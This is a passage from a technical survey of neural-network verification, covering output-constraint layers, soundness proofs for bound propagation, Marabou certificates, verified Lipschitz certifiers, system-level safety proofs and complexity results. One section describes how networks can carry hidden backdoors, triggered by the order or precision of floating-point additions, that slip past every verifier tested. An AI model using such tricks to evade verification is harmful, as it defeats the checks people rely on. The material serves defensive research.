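For a classifier, a limit on how far scores move does not show whether the label changes. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) makes this criticism of earlier tools that compared two copies of a network, and presents VHAGaR, a verifier that encodes two copies of a classifier. The property must still exclude inputs near a boundary between classes, for instance by requiring the same label only where the network is sufficiently confident.

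A network with 1-Lipschitz layers has a proven limit, as soon as training ends, on how far apart its outputs can be for any two inputs, but it is less accurate on difficult image tasks. Checking after training lets the designer train any network, but so far the check often fails to give an answer, even for small networks.

### Layers that enforce output constraints

The simplest property to build in is a limit on the output. To ensure that network B never returns more than 1, a designer can replace its output y with min(y, 1), which equals 1 − ReLU(1 − y). The new network satisfies the limit for all inputs and all weights. This property is structural, but proving it requires no induction because the proof uses only the last step of the computation.

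HardNet, which Youngjae Min and Navid Azizan introduced in 2024, extends the idea to several linear constraints at once. Let y be the vector of outputs, and suppose it must satisfy A·y ≤ b, where the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input. HardNet's last layer returns

y − A⁺·ReLU(A·y − b)

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If no row of A is a combination of the others, then A·A⁺ is the identity matrix, and multiplying the formula by A gives A·y − ReLU(A·y − b). Each entry of this result is the smaller of the corresponding entries of A·y and b, so the constraints hold for every y. For example, if two outputs must add up to at most 1 and the network computes (1, 2), their sum is 2 over the limit. The layer subtracts 1 from each output and returns (0, 1).

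HardNet's formula requires independent constraints, so it cannot handle more constraints than outputs, such as y1 ≤ 1, y2 ≤ 1 and y1 + y2 ≤ 1 on two outputs. Other layers use an iterative solver to find the nearest permitted output, which takes longer and may leave a small violation if the solver stops early. Rounding can also cause a small violation in HardNet's formula, but not in min(y, 1), which only compares two numbers.

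These layers barely restrict what a network can represent. If the function to be learned never exceeds 1, replacing y by min(y, 1) never moves the output further from the correct value. However, the layers can make training harder. When y exceeds 1, small changes to the weights do not affect the output, so the example provides no gradient. Designers can reduce this problem by training without the layer at first.

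Such a layer could enforce the ACAS Xu property φ1 by testing the conditions on distance and speed and capping the score for "clear of conflict" at 1,500, but the score might then jump as the intruder crosses the distance threshold. The cap could also change the network's advice. If "clear of conflict" scored 1,600 and a weak left turn 1,550, the advice would switch from the turn to "clear of conflict".

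For φ3, a layer could raise the score for "clear of conflict" just above the lowest other score whenever an intruder is approaching from close ahead. The system would then always advise a turn, but possibly in the wrong direction. A verifier would instead report a counterexample, which the designers could investigate before deciding how to change the network.

An output layer of this kind works only if the constraint can be computed from the current input. It cannot enforce correct labels for images near a new photograph, because the photograph's correct label would have to be known already. Nor can it enforce monotonicity or a Lipschitz constant by constraining each output separately, because those properties compare outputs for different inputs.

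Checking an output constraint after training is easier than checking global robustness because it requires only one copy of the network. However, the check may not finish in time, and a proof covers only the stated inputs. The check can also show that a layer that enforces the constraint is unnecessary. For example, branch and bound proved that network B's output is at most 4/3 on the unit square, so the designer could remove a cap at 1.5 without changing any output there.

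## Proofs that combine the two kinds

When a verifier reports that network B never returns more than 1.5 on the unit square, the result concerns one network. The reason to trust it is a claim about all networks. Let V(F, X, Y) be the verifier's answer for a network F, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. In these terms, soundness means that

for all F, X and Y: V(F, X, Y) = "proved" implies that F(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

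For any fixed X and Y, this is a structural property. Q1 is the condition that the verifier reports "proved" for F, and Q2 is a reachability property of F. Researchers need to prove the theorem only once. Whenever a later run of the verifier reports "proved" for a particular network, that network satisfies Q1, and the theorem implies that it also satisfies Q2.

Induction does not work directly on this statement, because the verifier's result about Y does not apply to the network without its last layer. The proof needs a stronger claim about every value inside the network, one that still holds when the last layer is removed.

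### Soundness of interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, which gave the range −2 to 2 for network B, has the simplest proof of this kind. It treats the network as a computation graph, a list of operations in which each operation uses only trained numbers and values from earlier in the list. For network B the list is

v1 = x1
v2 = x2
v3 = v1 + 2·v2 − 1
v4 = 3·v1 + v2 − 2
v5 = ReLU(v3)
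v6 = ReLU(v4)
v7 = v5 − v6

The method computes a range from l_i to u_i for each value v_i. The claim to prove is that l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i for every i and every input in the given box.

Each type of operation has to satisfy a local condition: if its operands lie in their ranges, its result lies in the range that the method computes from them. Take a weighted sum w1·a1 + … + wn·an + b in which each a_j lies between l_j and u_j. Then

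if w_j ≥ 0: w_j·l_j ≤ w_j·a_j ≤ w_j·u_j
if w_j < 0: w_j·u_j ≤ w_j·a_j ≤ w_j·l_j

The method adds b to the sum of the left-hand sides to get a lower bound on the weighted sum, and to the sum of the right-hand sides to get an upper bound. For ReLU, the method applies the function to both bounds. Since ReLU never decreases, l ≤ a ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ ReLU(u).

The rest of the proof is by induction along the list. The inputs lie in their ranges by assumption. For a later operation i, suppose that all values before v_i lie in their ranges. These include the operands of operation i, so by the local condition, v_i lies in its range too. Every value in the list therefore lies in its range. If the range of the output lies inside Y, so does every output of the network, and the method may report "proved".

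The induction works because a list of operations still meets all the conditions after its last operation is removed. The proof doesn't require the operations to be arranged in layers, so it also covers networks with branches and skip connections. Unlike the monotonicity theorem, it places no condition on the weights, so it applies to any network that training can produce from these operations.

A single wrong local rule can invalidate the whole proof. For example, if a programmer subtracts ranges endpoint by endpoint, [0, 2] minus [0, 2] gives [0 − 0, 2 − 2], or [0, 0]. The tool would then "prove" that network B always returns 0, although it returns −1 at (1, 0).

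CROWN's soundness proof follows the same pattern. Two linear functions of the network's inputs bound each v_i, and the local condition for ReLU is that one of its bounding lines lies above it and the other below. If a verifier also splits neurons, its proof must also show that every input falls into at least one of the cases.

### TorchLean's shared definition

A soundness theorem applies to a mathematical definition of the network, which the program that runs may not match. Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a standard file format, which the verifier then interprets in its own way. A mistake at any step, such as an incorrect attention mask or convention for padding the edges of an image, can produce a valid proof about a different function from the one intended.

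George and colleagues designed TorchLean to avoid such mismatches by using one computation graph for every purpose. TorchLean defines each operation once in Lean and can evaluate the same graph on real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, ranges or linear bounds. They proved two versions of the soundness theorem for interval bound propagation, one for any table of ranges that agrees with the local rules, whatever program produced it, and one for the Lean function that computes the ranges. Both versions require the operations to be supported and in a valid order. For CROWN, they proved the local conditions for only some operations.

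The version about tables lets a fast outside tool compute the bounds and write them to a file. Lean then recomputes the bounds for each operation from those of its operands. A range in the file may be wider than the recomputed one, but if it is narrower, Lean rejects the file. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the outside tool being correct.

George and colleagues tried this arrangement on 30 queries about fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits:

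| Source of the bounds | Queries proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, intervals | 0 of 30 | 6 seconds |
| Lean, CROWN | 6 of 30 | 23 seconds |
| Lean, CROWN with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14 seconds |
| Outside tool, α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8 seconds |

The 13 results from the outside tool still need checking in Lean before they count as TorchLean results. Importing slopes that another program had optimised saved time but did not prove any more queries. George and colleagues suggest that further progress will require either tighter ranges inside the network or splitting.

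Even the six results from Lean are not complete formal proofs. An unverified Python script translated the network and the query into a format that Lean could read. Lean also ran the checks in ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, for speed. External code carries out those operations, and Lean's kernel cannot reason about them, so a rounding error in a bound could go unnoticed.

In a second test, a classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. Lean certified 318 of the 360 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel value, and each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. This is a very easy case because the classifier is a single linear layer with no ReLU.

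The criterion was also stricter than necessary. It required the lowest possible score of the chosen class to exceed the highest possible score of every other class, even though the two extremes may never occur for the same input. Some images that failed the check may therefore be robust.

### Certificates from Marabou

Marabou is a large program with many optimisations, and proving all of its code correct would be nearly impossible. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, instead check its individual answers. If Marabou finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. If Marabou reports that no counterexample exists, it supplies a certificate structured as a tree. Each fork splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases, and each leaf contains the numbers needed to prove that case impossible.

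Network B shows what those numbers do. Let y be its output, and suppose some input in the unit square gives y ≥ 1.5. If h1 is inactive, that input would have to satisfy

y − 1.5 ≥ 0
−h1 ≥ 0
h2 ≥ 0
h1 − h2 − y = 0

The left-hand sides add up to −1.5. But a sum of numbers that are all at least zero cannot be negative, so the input does not exist.

The active case needs multipliers. Here h1 equals x1 + 2·x2 − 1, and h2 is at least 3·x1 + x2 − 2 because ReLU never returns less than its input. The leaf contains the fractions in the following list:

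1 · (y − 1.5)
1/3 · (h2 − 3·x1 − x2 + 2)
2/3 · h2
5/3 · (1 − x2)
1 · (h1 − h2 − y)
1 · (x1 + 2·x2 − 1 − h1)

A real counterexample would make the first four expressions at least zero and the last two exactly zero, so their total could not be negative. But the variables cancel, and the total is −1/6. Marabou has to search for suitable multipliers, while a checker only has to multiply and add. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

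An earlier checker for these certificates, written in C++, used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one, Imarabou, in Imandra, which calculates with exact numbers and can prove theorems about programs written in it. They proved that a negative total rules out every solution of the linear constraints at a leaf. Only this direction of Farkas' lemma matters for soundness. If no multipliers existed, Marabou would fail to produce a certificate, but the checker would not accept a false one.

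They also proved that the active and inactive cases together cover every possibility. Marabou tightens the ranges of variables as it runs, using eight rules about ReLU. One rule derives an upper bound on a neuron's output from an upper bound on its sum. Imandra proved all eight rules correct automatically.

These are what an induction on the tree needs. At a leaf, the total rules out every counterexample. At a fork, any counterexample would fall into one of the two branches, and the induction hypothesis rules it out in both. However, Desmartin and colleagues left to future work the complete theorem, which states that Imarabou accepts a tree only if the query has no solution. The check also starts from Marabou's list of equations and bounds, so it would not detect a mistake in translating the network into that list.

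On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker and Imarabou both accepted every certificate, but Imarabou's exact checking took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker's 0.05 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures that they chose to make the proofs easier, and they expect that others would be faster. Harder queries also produce more to check, because a certificate has a leaf for every case that Marabou had to rule out.

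### A verified Lipschitz certifier

A certifier based on Lipschitz constants does not need to search, so it is short enough to verify in full. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes one written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks programs against their preconditions and postconditions.

Their function Certify takes three arguments: a vector of scores s, a radius e, and a table L. The entry L[i][k] is a limit on how fast the difference between scores i and k can change as the input moves, measured in Euclidean distance. If class k has the highest score, Certify returns "true" when

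s_k − s_i > e·L[i][k] for every other class i

The theorem that Dafny checked is:

Suppose Certify(s, e, L) returns "true". Then for every network N for which L is valid, and every input x with N(x) = s, N gives every input within distance e of x the same label as x.

Certify does not take the network as an argument, so the theorem must hold for every network that could have produced those scores. Each call to Certify then gives a reachability result about one network and one ball around x.

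A second verified program computes the table. For each pair of classes, it starts with the norm of the difference between their rows in the last weight matrix. It then multiplies by the norm of each earlier matrix, working back towards the input, which gives a version of the Lipschitz product bound for a difference of scores. Dafny checks that the product is a valid bound for the layers covered so far, both at the start and after each multiplication. The proof is again by induction on layers, but it adds layers at the input end.

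The product is valid only if no norm is too small. The usual algorithm, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. It approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe value. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M by MᵀM a total of n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes the 2^n-th root of that. For the first weight matrix of network B, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), the norm is about 3.6180, and the methods give

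power method, starting from (1, 0): 3.1623, then 3.6056
Gram iteration with n = 0, 1 and 2: 3.8730, 3.6371 and 3.6182

Tobler and colleagues based their design on an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which they found could certify outputs that were not robust. One bug made it underestimate the norms of matrices with small weights. To exploit this, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which left the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged. The earlier certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found inputs within that radius that changed the label for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A second bug made the earlier certifier accept any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change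 could break the tie.

The verified certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output, regardless of the network's size. Computing the table took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, and 19 hours for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. At a radius of 0.3, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of the digit images, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified one.

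The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were much weaker. Only 35.95% of the test images were both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 0.141, while the best unverified systems reach 78.1%. Most of this gap arises because the certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks. The CIFAR-10 network labelled just 57.7% of images correctly even without perturbation.

The current version also requires all biases to be zero. This should be easy to fix, since biases cancel when comparing two inputs. The Dafny proof assumes several facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts that make Gram iteration safe. These are standard theorems, but a mistake in writing one down would undermine the proof.

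### From a network to a whole system

Users of a control network usually care about the machine it controls. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, divide the proof that such a machine is safe into two parts. Let N be the trained network, ψ a specification for it, and Safe(f) the claim that the whole system is safe with f as its controller. The two parts are

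ψ(N)
for all f: ψ(f) implies Safe(f)

The first is a reachability property, which a neural network verifier can settle. The second has the structural form, with ψ as Q1. Its proof is by induction over time and uses only ψ, so it needs no information about the layers or weights of f, and the controller need not be a neural network.

Their example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step, the wind speed w changes by some amount a, and the car's sideways position p, sensor reading s and sideways velocity v change as follows:

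w(t + 1) = w(t) + a, with |a| ≤ 1
p(t + 1) = p(t) + v(t) + w(t + 1)
s(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + e(t + 1), with |e(t + 1)| ≤ 0.25
v(t + 1) = v(t) + f(s(t + 1), s(t))

The controller f sees only the two latest sensor readings. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road. The specification ψ for the controller is

if |x0| ≤ 3.25 and |x1| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25

In other words, f has to stay within 1.25 of the simple formula x1 − 2·x0.

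Suppose the road extends 3 units to either side of its centre, and the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind. After one step it is at most 1 unit from the centre. For the inductive step, suppose the car is on the road at times t and t + 1. Both sensor readings are then at most 3.25 in size, so ψ applies. Let d be the difference between f's output and the formula, so that |d| < 1.25. The equation for the position gives v(t) + w(t + 1) = p(t + 1) − p(t), and therefore

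p(t + 2) = p(t + 1) + v(t + 1) + w(t + 2)
= 2·p(t + 1) − p(t) + f(s(t + 1), s(t)) + a
= 2·p(t + 1) − p(t) − 2·s(t + 1) + s(t) + d + a
= −2·e(t + 1) + e(t) + d + a

Here a is the latest change in the wind. The size of the last line is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road at time t + 2, and the induction continues forever.

The proof has no numerical slack. If ψ allowed f to differ from the formula by up to 1.5, the bound would be 3.25 and the inductive step would fail.

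Automatic tools that track the network and its environment together usually prove safety only for a limited number of steps. In the car example, the wind speed can keep rising while the velocity keeps changing to compensate, so separate ranges for the two grow without limit. The induction succeeds because it uses their sum, which stays small.

Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues extend, connects the two parts of the proof. A user writes ψ once, and Vehicle turns it into a loss function for training the network, queries for Marabou, and a statement for a theorem prover, where it serves as a lemma about the controller. For the car, Marabou would look for two readings between −3.25 and 3.25 at which f(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1 is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. If engineers retrain the network, they repeat only this search, and the induction over time still applies.

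Teuber and colleagues had earlier combined a verifier with a theorem prover in a similar way, but they joined the two results by hand, so nothing guaranteed that the verifier had checked the property the theorem needed. Generating both versions of the property from one text removes this risk, although the conclusion still depends on Marabou's answer being correct and on the equations accurately describing the real car.

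Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra. They also used Rocq to prove that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. They modelled the device with differential equations, in which time is continuous, so induction over steps is not enough. The proof relies on exponential decay instead. They believe it is the first such result for a continuous system with a neural controller in a general-purpose theorem prover.

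### Theorems about real numbers, networks that round

Imarabou and the Dafny certifier calculate with exact fractions, so rounding cannot cause errors in their checks. But their theorems are about a network that computes with real numbers, whereas the running network rounds. For example, the scores passed to Certify are normally not exactly N(x), so Certify's theorem does not strictly apply to them.

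*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this difference can make a robustness claim false. It presented efficient ways to find inputs that show two verifiers are unsound. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, this attack requires the verifier and the running network to use different numerical precision. Their paper describes attacks without this restriction.

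Their main concern is the order of additions. A 64-bit floating-point number cannot represent 2^53 + 1, which rounds to 2^53. Hence

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Some verifiers account for rounding by rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. The range then contains the exact result, but it may not contain the rounded result that the network computes. For example, if the verifier adds the three numbers in the second order, no rounding occurs and the range is [1, 1], but a network that adds them in the first order returns 0. The soundness theorem still holds because the exact sum is 1, but it does not cover the rounded arithmetic that the network uses when it runs.

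An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. A neuron that computes it outputs 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and later layers can change the network's behaviour accordingly. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Exact arithmetic would not have helped, because a verifier using it would also have computed 1.

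The order of additions can even vary between runs on the same machine, because parallel hardware adds numbers as they become available. Szász and colleagues therefore define a running network's output as the set of all results that can occur, and require every result to satisfy the property. They know of no verifier that is sound in this sense when the order can vary, and they dispute Singh and colleagues' explicit claim to have achieved such soundness.

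The backdoors require an attacker who supplies the weights and knows where the network will run. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a sum in which two enormous numbers cancel. Even without a backdoor, rounding matters when an input lies very close to the boundary between two classes. The paper cites work in which reordering operations alone produced adversarial inputs.

One way out is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly, so that a verifier can work with a known limit on the rounding error. Another is to prove how far rounding can move the output. George and colleagues do this in TorchLean with a further induction along the computation graph. The claim is that each rounded value v_i′ satisfies

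|v_i′ − v_i| ≤ ε_i

where v_i is the exact value. Each operation again needs a local condition. For an addition, the new error is at most the sum of the two old errors plus the rounding of the result. ReLU adds no error, because it never moves two numbers further apart and does not round.

Such a theorem extends a proof about real numbers to the network computed with rounding, provided the proof leaves a margin larger than the rounding error. For example, Network B's exact output is at most 4/3 on the unit square. If rounding changes the output by less than 1/6, the computed output is still below 1.5.

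An error limit can also cover every order of addition. For n numbers, the standard limit is about n − 1 times the relative rounding error times the sum of their sizes. For 2^53, 1 and −2^53, the limit is about 4, so a verifier that used it would not conclude that the sum is 1. Wider limits make true properties harder to prove. Szász and colleagues also argue that verifying deployed networks soundly takes considerably more computation.

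TorchLean also includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. George and colleagues proved that its basic operations return the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined. But one stage of a search for counterexamples for a control network took 1,212 seconds in the Lean model, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. The model also doesn't describe any particular chip, so a theorem about a running network has to assume that the hardware agrees with the model, including how it rounds, whether it merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, and in what order it adds. George and colleagues state this assumption in the theorem but do not prove it for any device.

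## What each kind can express and what it costs

A claim about neural networks always leaves something open. It may cover many inputs, many settings of the weights or networks of many sizes. The following list runs from narrow claims to broad ones:

input only: network B returns at most 1.5 on the unit square
weights within small intervals: this remains true if each weight and bias of B changes by up to 0.01
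all weights of one architecture: every network with B's architecture and no negative weights is monotone
networks of any size: every fully connected ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone
inputs of any size: a given network that reads graphs never returns 0, however large the graph

A reachability property lets only the input vary. If the weights can vary too, even slightly, the claim takes the structural form, where Q1 is a condition on the weights.

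Complexity theory measures how hard it is for an algorithm to decide every claim of a given type, but individual claims can be much easier. The monotonicity theorem covers infinitely many networks and can be proved in a few lines, while a verifier can run for days checking one property of one network.

### Varying the input

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution (here, a counterexample) in time polynomial in the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

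To show that verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find truth values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not x" as 1 − x, and "x or y or z" as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

This equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The sum over n clauses is n exactly when every clause is true. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT.

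However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude these, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the added neurons do not work. For example, they let through the value 1/2. If every input is 1/2, each clause receives a total of 1.5 and counts as true, even when the formula is contradictory. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by requiring that

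ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = 0

which holds only if x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but had not shown that there is always a counterexample short enough to check in polynomial time when the property fails. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU neurons are active. This leaves a set of linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the inequalities have a solution, they have one with a limited number of digits. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

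The problem stays at least as hard as 3-SAT even if the network has only one hidden layer and one output, or if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive and one negative.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that the difficulty of verification does not, in general, depend on exact coincidences between weights that small random errors would destroy. In his model, an adversary chooses a network, and every weight and bias then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no verifier that always answers correctly has a polynomial expected running time on all such networks. In the proof, a formula with m clauses becomes a network whose largest output is at least m/60 above or below the threshold, and the noise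 changes the verdict with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Comparing two runs of a network does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity, or two networks for equivalence, is co-NP-complete. Checking ordinary properties of a single run is also co-NP-complete ("co-" because the task is to show that no counterexample exists). A second copy of the network can slow a verifier down enormously, but it doesn't require a new kind of algorithm.

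Some security properties need more than robustness queries. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an attacker activates with a trigger, such as a small sticker that makes an image classifier return the attacker's chosen label whatever else the image shows. To find a backdoor, a verifier has to decide whether any single trigger works for all inputs. Wurm proved that this problem is complete for the next level of complexity above NP when the trigger's entries come from a finite set of values. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial number of robustness queries can solve it. VNN-LIB cannot express this property either.

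When activation functions contain exponentials, there may be no algorithm that settles every verification question. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers. He then asked whether this remains true if statements may also contain exponentials, a question from the 1950s that was still open in 2023. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that can use ReLU, the sigmoid exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), tanh and a logarithmic activation function. It shows that an algorithm can settle every verification question about these networks if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

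The difficulty disappears if users accept a small error. Isac and colleagues point out that deciding whether an output can come within a tolerance ε of a threshold is NP-complete, as for ReLU. *Verisig* (2018) had already noted that relaxing every constraint slightly makes the problem decidable. It also proved that exact reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions. The monotonicity theorem avoids the issue because its proof uses only the fact that the activation functions never decrease.

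### Varying the weights

When the weights are fixed, each neuron's weighted sum is linear in the unknown values. If the weights can vary too, the sum contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. For example, two neurons in a row with weights a and b, and no activation function, turn the input 1 into a·b, so requiring an output of 1 gives the nonlinear constraint a·b = 1.

Wurm shows that deciding whether some input and some permitted weights violate a property is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. Complete problems for this class are equivalent to deciding whether a polynomial in several variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. The class contains NP, and researchers generally believe it is larger. The result holds even for networks without activation functions, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed. It also holds when each weight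 can vary only within a very small interval. Wurm is motivated by hardware faults, such as memory bits flipped by attacks or radiation.

These results concern exact answers, but a rough bound is often enough. Suppose each of network B's eight weights and biases changes by at most 0.01. On the unit square, each hidden neuron's value then changes by at most 0.03, because its sum contains two inputs of at most 1 and a bias. That value is therefore at most 2.03, so changing the neuron's output weight by 0.01 moves the output by at most about 0.02 more. Together, the two neurons move the output by at most about 0.1. B's exact maximum is 4/3, so the output of every network in this family stays below 1.44, which is within the limit of 1.5.

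*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) uses induction on layers to derive a general bound on how much the margin between two classes can change when the weights of every layer vary. Like the Lipschitz product bound, this bound can become very loose in deep networks.

The training problem is to decide whether any choice of weights for a given architecture fits the data. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, but their proof relied on networks with unusual connections. They conjectured that the same is true of ordinary fully connected networks. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even with only two inputs and two outputs. With one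 output, the problem is NP-complete. They also found data sets of whole numbers that only irrational weights can fit exactly.

Their paper is about training and does not discuss structural properties, but we can infer a consequence for them. If no weights fit the data, then every network with that architecture gets at least one example wrong, which is a structural claim. An algorithm that could decide all claims about all the weights of an architecture could therefore also decide whether a data set can be fitted. This does not make any particular theorem hard to prove.

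For a fixed ReLU architecture, such an algorithm exists in principle. The network has finitely many weights, and ReLU can be defined with comparisons, so Tarski's method applies to any claim that uses only the operations he allowed. For example, the claim that every network with B's architecture and no negative weights is monotone becomes a statement about eight weights and biases and four input values. However, Bertschinger and colleagues note that the known algorithms for ∃ℝ-complete problems take time at least exponential in the number of variables. There are no general-purpose solvers for these problems comparable to those for NP-complete problems.

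### Varying the size

If a claim covers networks of any size, the number of weights has no limit, so no single formula about real numbers can express it. No algorithm can decide all claims of this type if Q1 may be any condition that a computer can check. To see why, take a computer program P and define

Q1(F): P stops within as many steps as F has layers
Q2(F): F returns 0 for every input

If P never stops, no network satisfies Q1, so the structural claim is trivially true. If P stops after k steps, every network with at least k layers satisfies Q1. Some of these networks return values other than 0, so the claim is false. An algorithm that decided this claim for every P could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

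By this argument, no prover can be guaranteed to find an induction proof whenever one is needed. Nobody would want to verify this particular claim, though, and natural conditions such as non-negative weights can lead to theorems that are easy to prove.

Reachability properties can be undecidable too if the inputs have no fixed size. Graph neural networks take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each node starts with a vector, and each layer computes a new vector for it from its current vector and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. A graph classifier adds up the final vectors of all nodes to produce one answer for the graph, while a node classifier produces an answer for a single node.

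Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every graph classifier, whether some graph makes it return 0. Their proof uses a puzzle that Emil Post published in 1946. Each tile in a given set has one word at the top and one at the bottom, and the task is to decide whether a row of these tiles, with repeats allowed, can spell the same text along the top and bottom. No algorithm solves this puzzle for every set of tiles. Sälzer and Lange encoded rows of tiles as graphs and built a classifier that can return 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. The proof requires that there be no limit on the size of the graphs, because a solution may need any number of tiles.

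Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is possible for node classifiers if the number of neighbours per node has a known limit. After k layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes at most k steps away. For example, with two layers and at most three neighbours per node, at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes affect the answer. A verifier can go through the finitely many ways of connecting them and treat each as an ordinary ReLU problem. Sälzer and Lange left open the cases between their two results.

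### Both kinds of proof in Imandra

Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra for both structural and reachability proofs, so we can roughly compare the effort each kind takes. For monotonicity, they had to find two lemmas, and the resulting theorem covers networks of every size.

Their robustness proofs needed less human thought but covered far less. They used the network that labels 9-by-9-pixel faces as happy or sad and checked one face of each kind. Each query took one line of code, which called a tactic named "blast" that turns the problem into a search over true and false values. Blast does not support real numbers, so they first converted the weights to integers. The results were:

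| Definition of robustness | Happy face | Sad face |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | violated (96 seconds) | violated (89 seconds) |
| Standard | proved (107 seconds) | proved (108 seconds) |
| Lipschitz | proved (111 seconds) | proved (117 seconds) |
| Strong classification | violated (90 seconds) | proved (89 seconds) |

These times are long if the queries were as small as the sample code suggests. In that code, the distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ, and Desmartin and colleagues suggest allowing only black and white pixels. With both choices and ε = 1, the ball contains 82 images, the original and 81 copies with one pixel changed, so running the network on each of them would answer the query. If the same distance applies to the two output scores, any network satisfies Lipschitz robustness with their value of L = 2, because at most two scores can differ.

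An AI system that writes structural proofs could reduce human effort without making the result less reliable, because the prover checks every proof the same way. People would still need to check that the theorem expresses the property they want.

### Matrices as lists or as functions

Blast did not finish on the ACAS Xu networks, even with integer weights. Desmartin and colleagues made progress only after they changed how Imandra stores matrices.

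They originally stored each matrix as a list of rows and each row as a list of numbers. A list is either empty or a first element followed by a shorter list, which is the form induction needs.

Lists are a poor choice when the network is fixed. To find the weight in row 30 and column 40, Imandra has to step through the preceding rows and then the preceding entries in that row. At each step it applies a recursive definition and checks whether the list has ended. This work adds up over thousands of weights, and it is unnecessary because the size of every matrix is already known.

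Desmartin and colleagues therefore redefined a matrix as a function that takes a row and column number and returns the weight. This lets Imandra look up any weight in one step. The function returns zero by default, so zero weights can be left out. But a function has no first element to remove, so this form is less suitable for induction.

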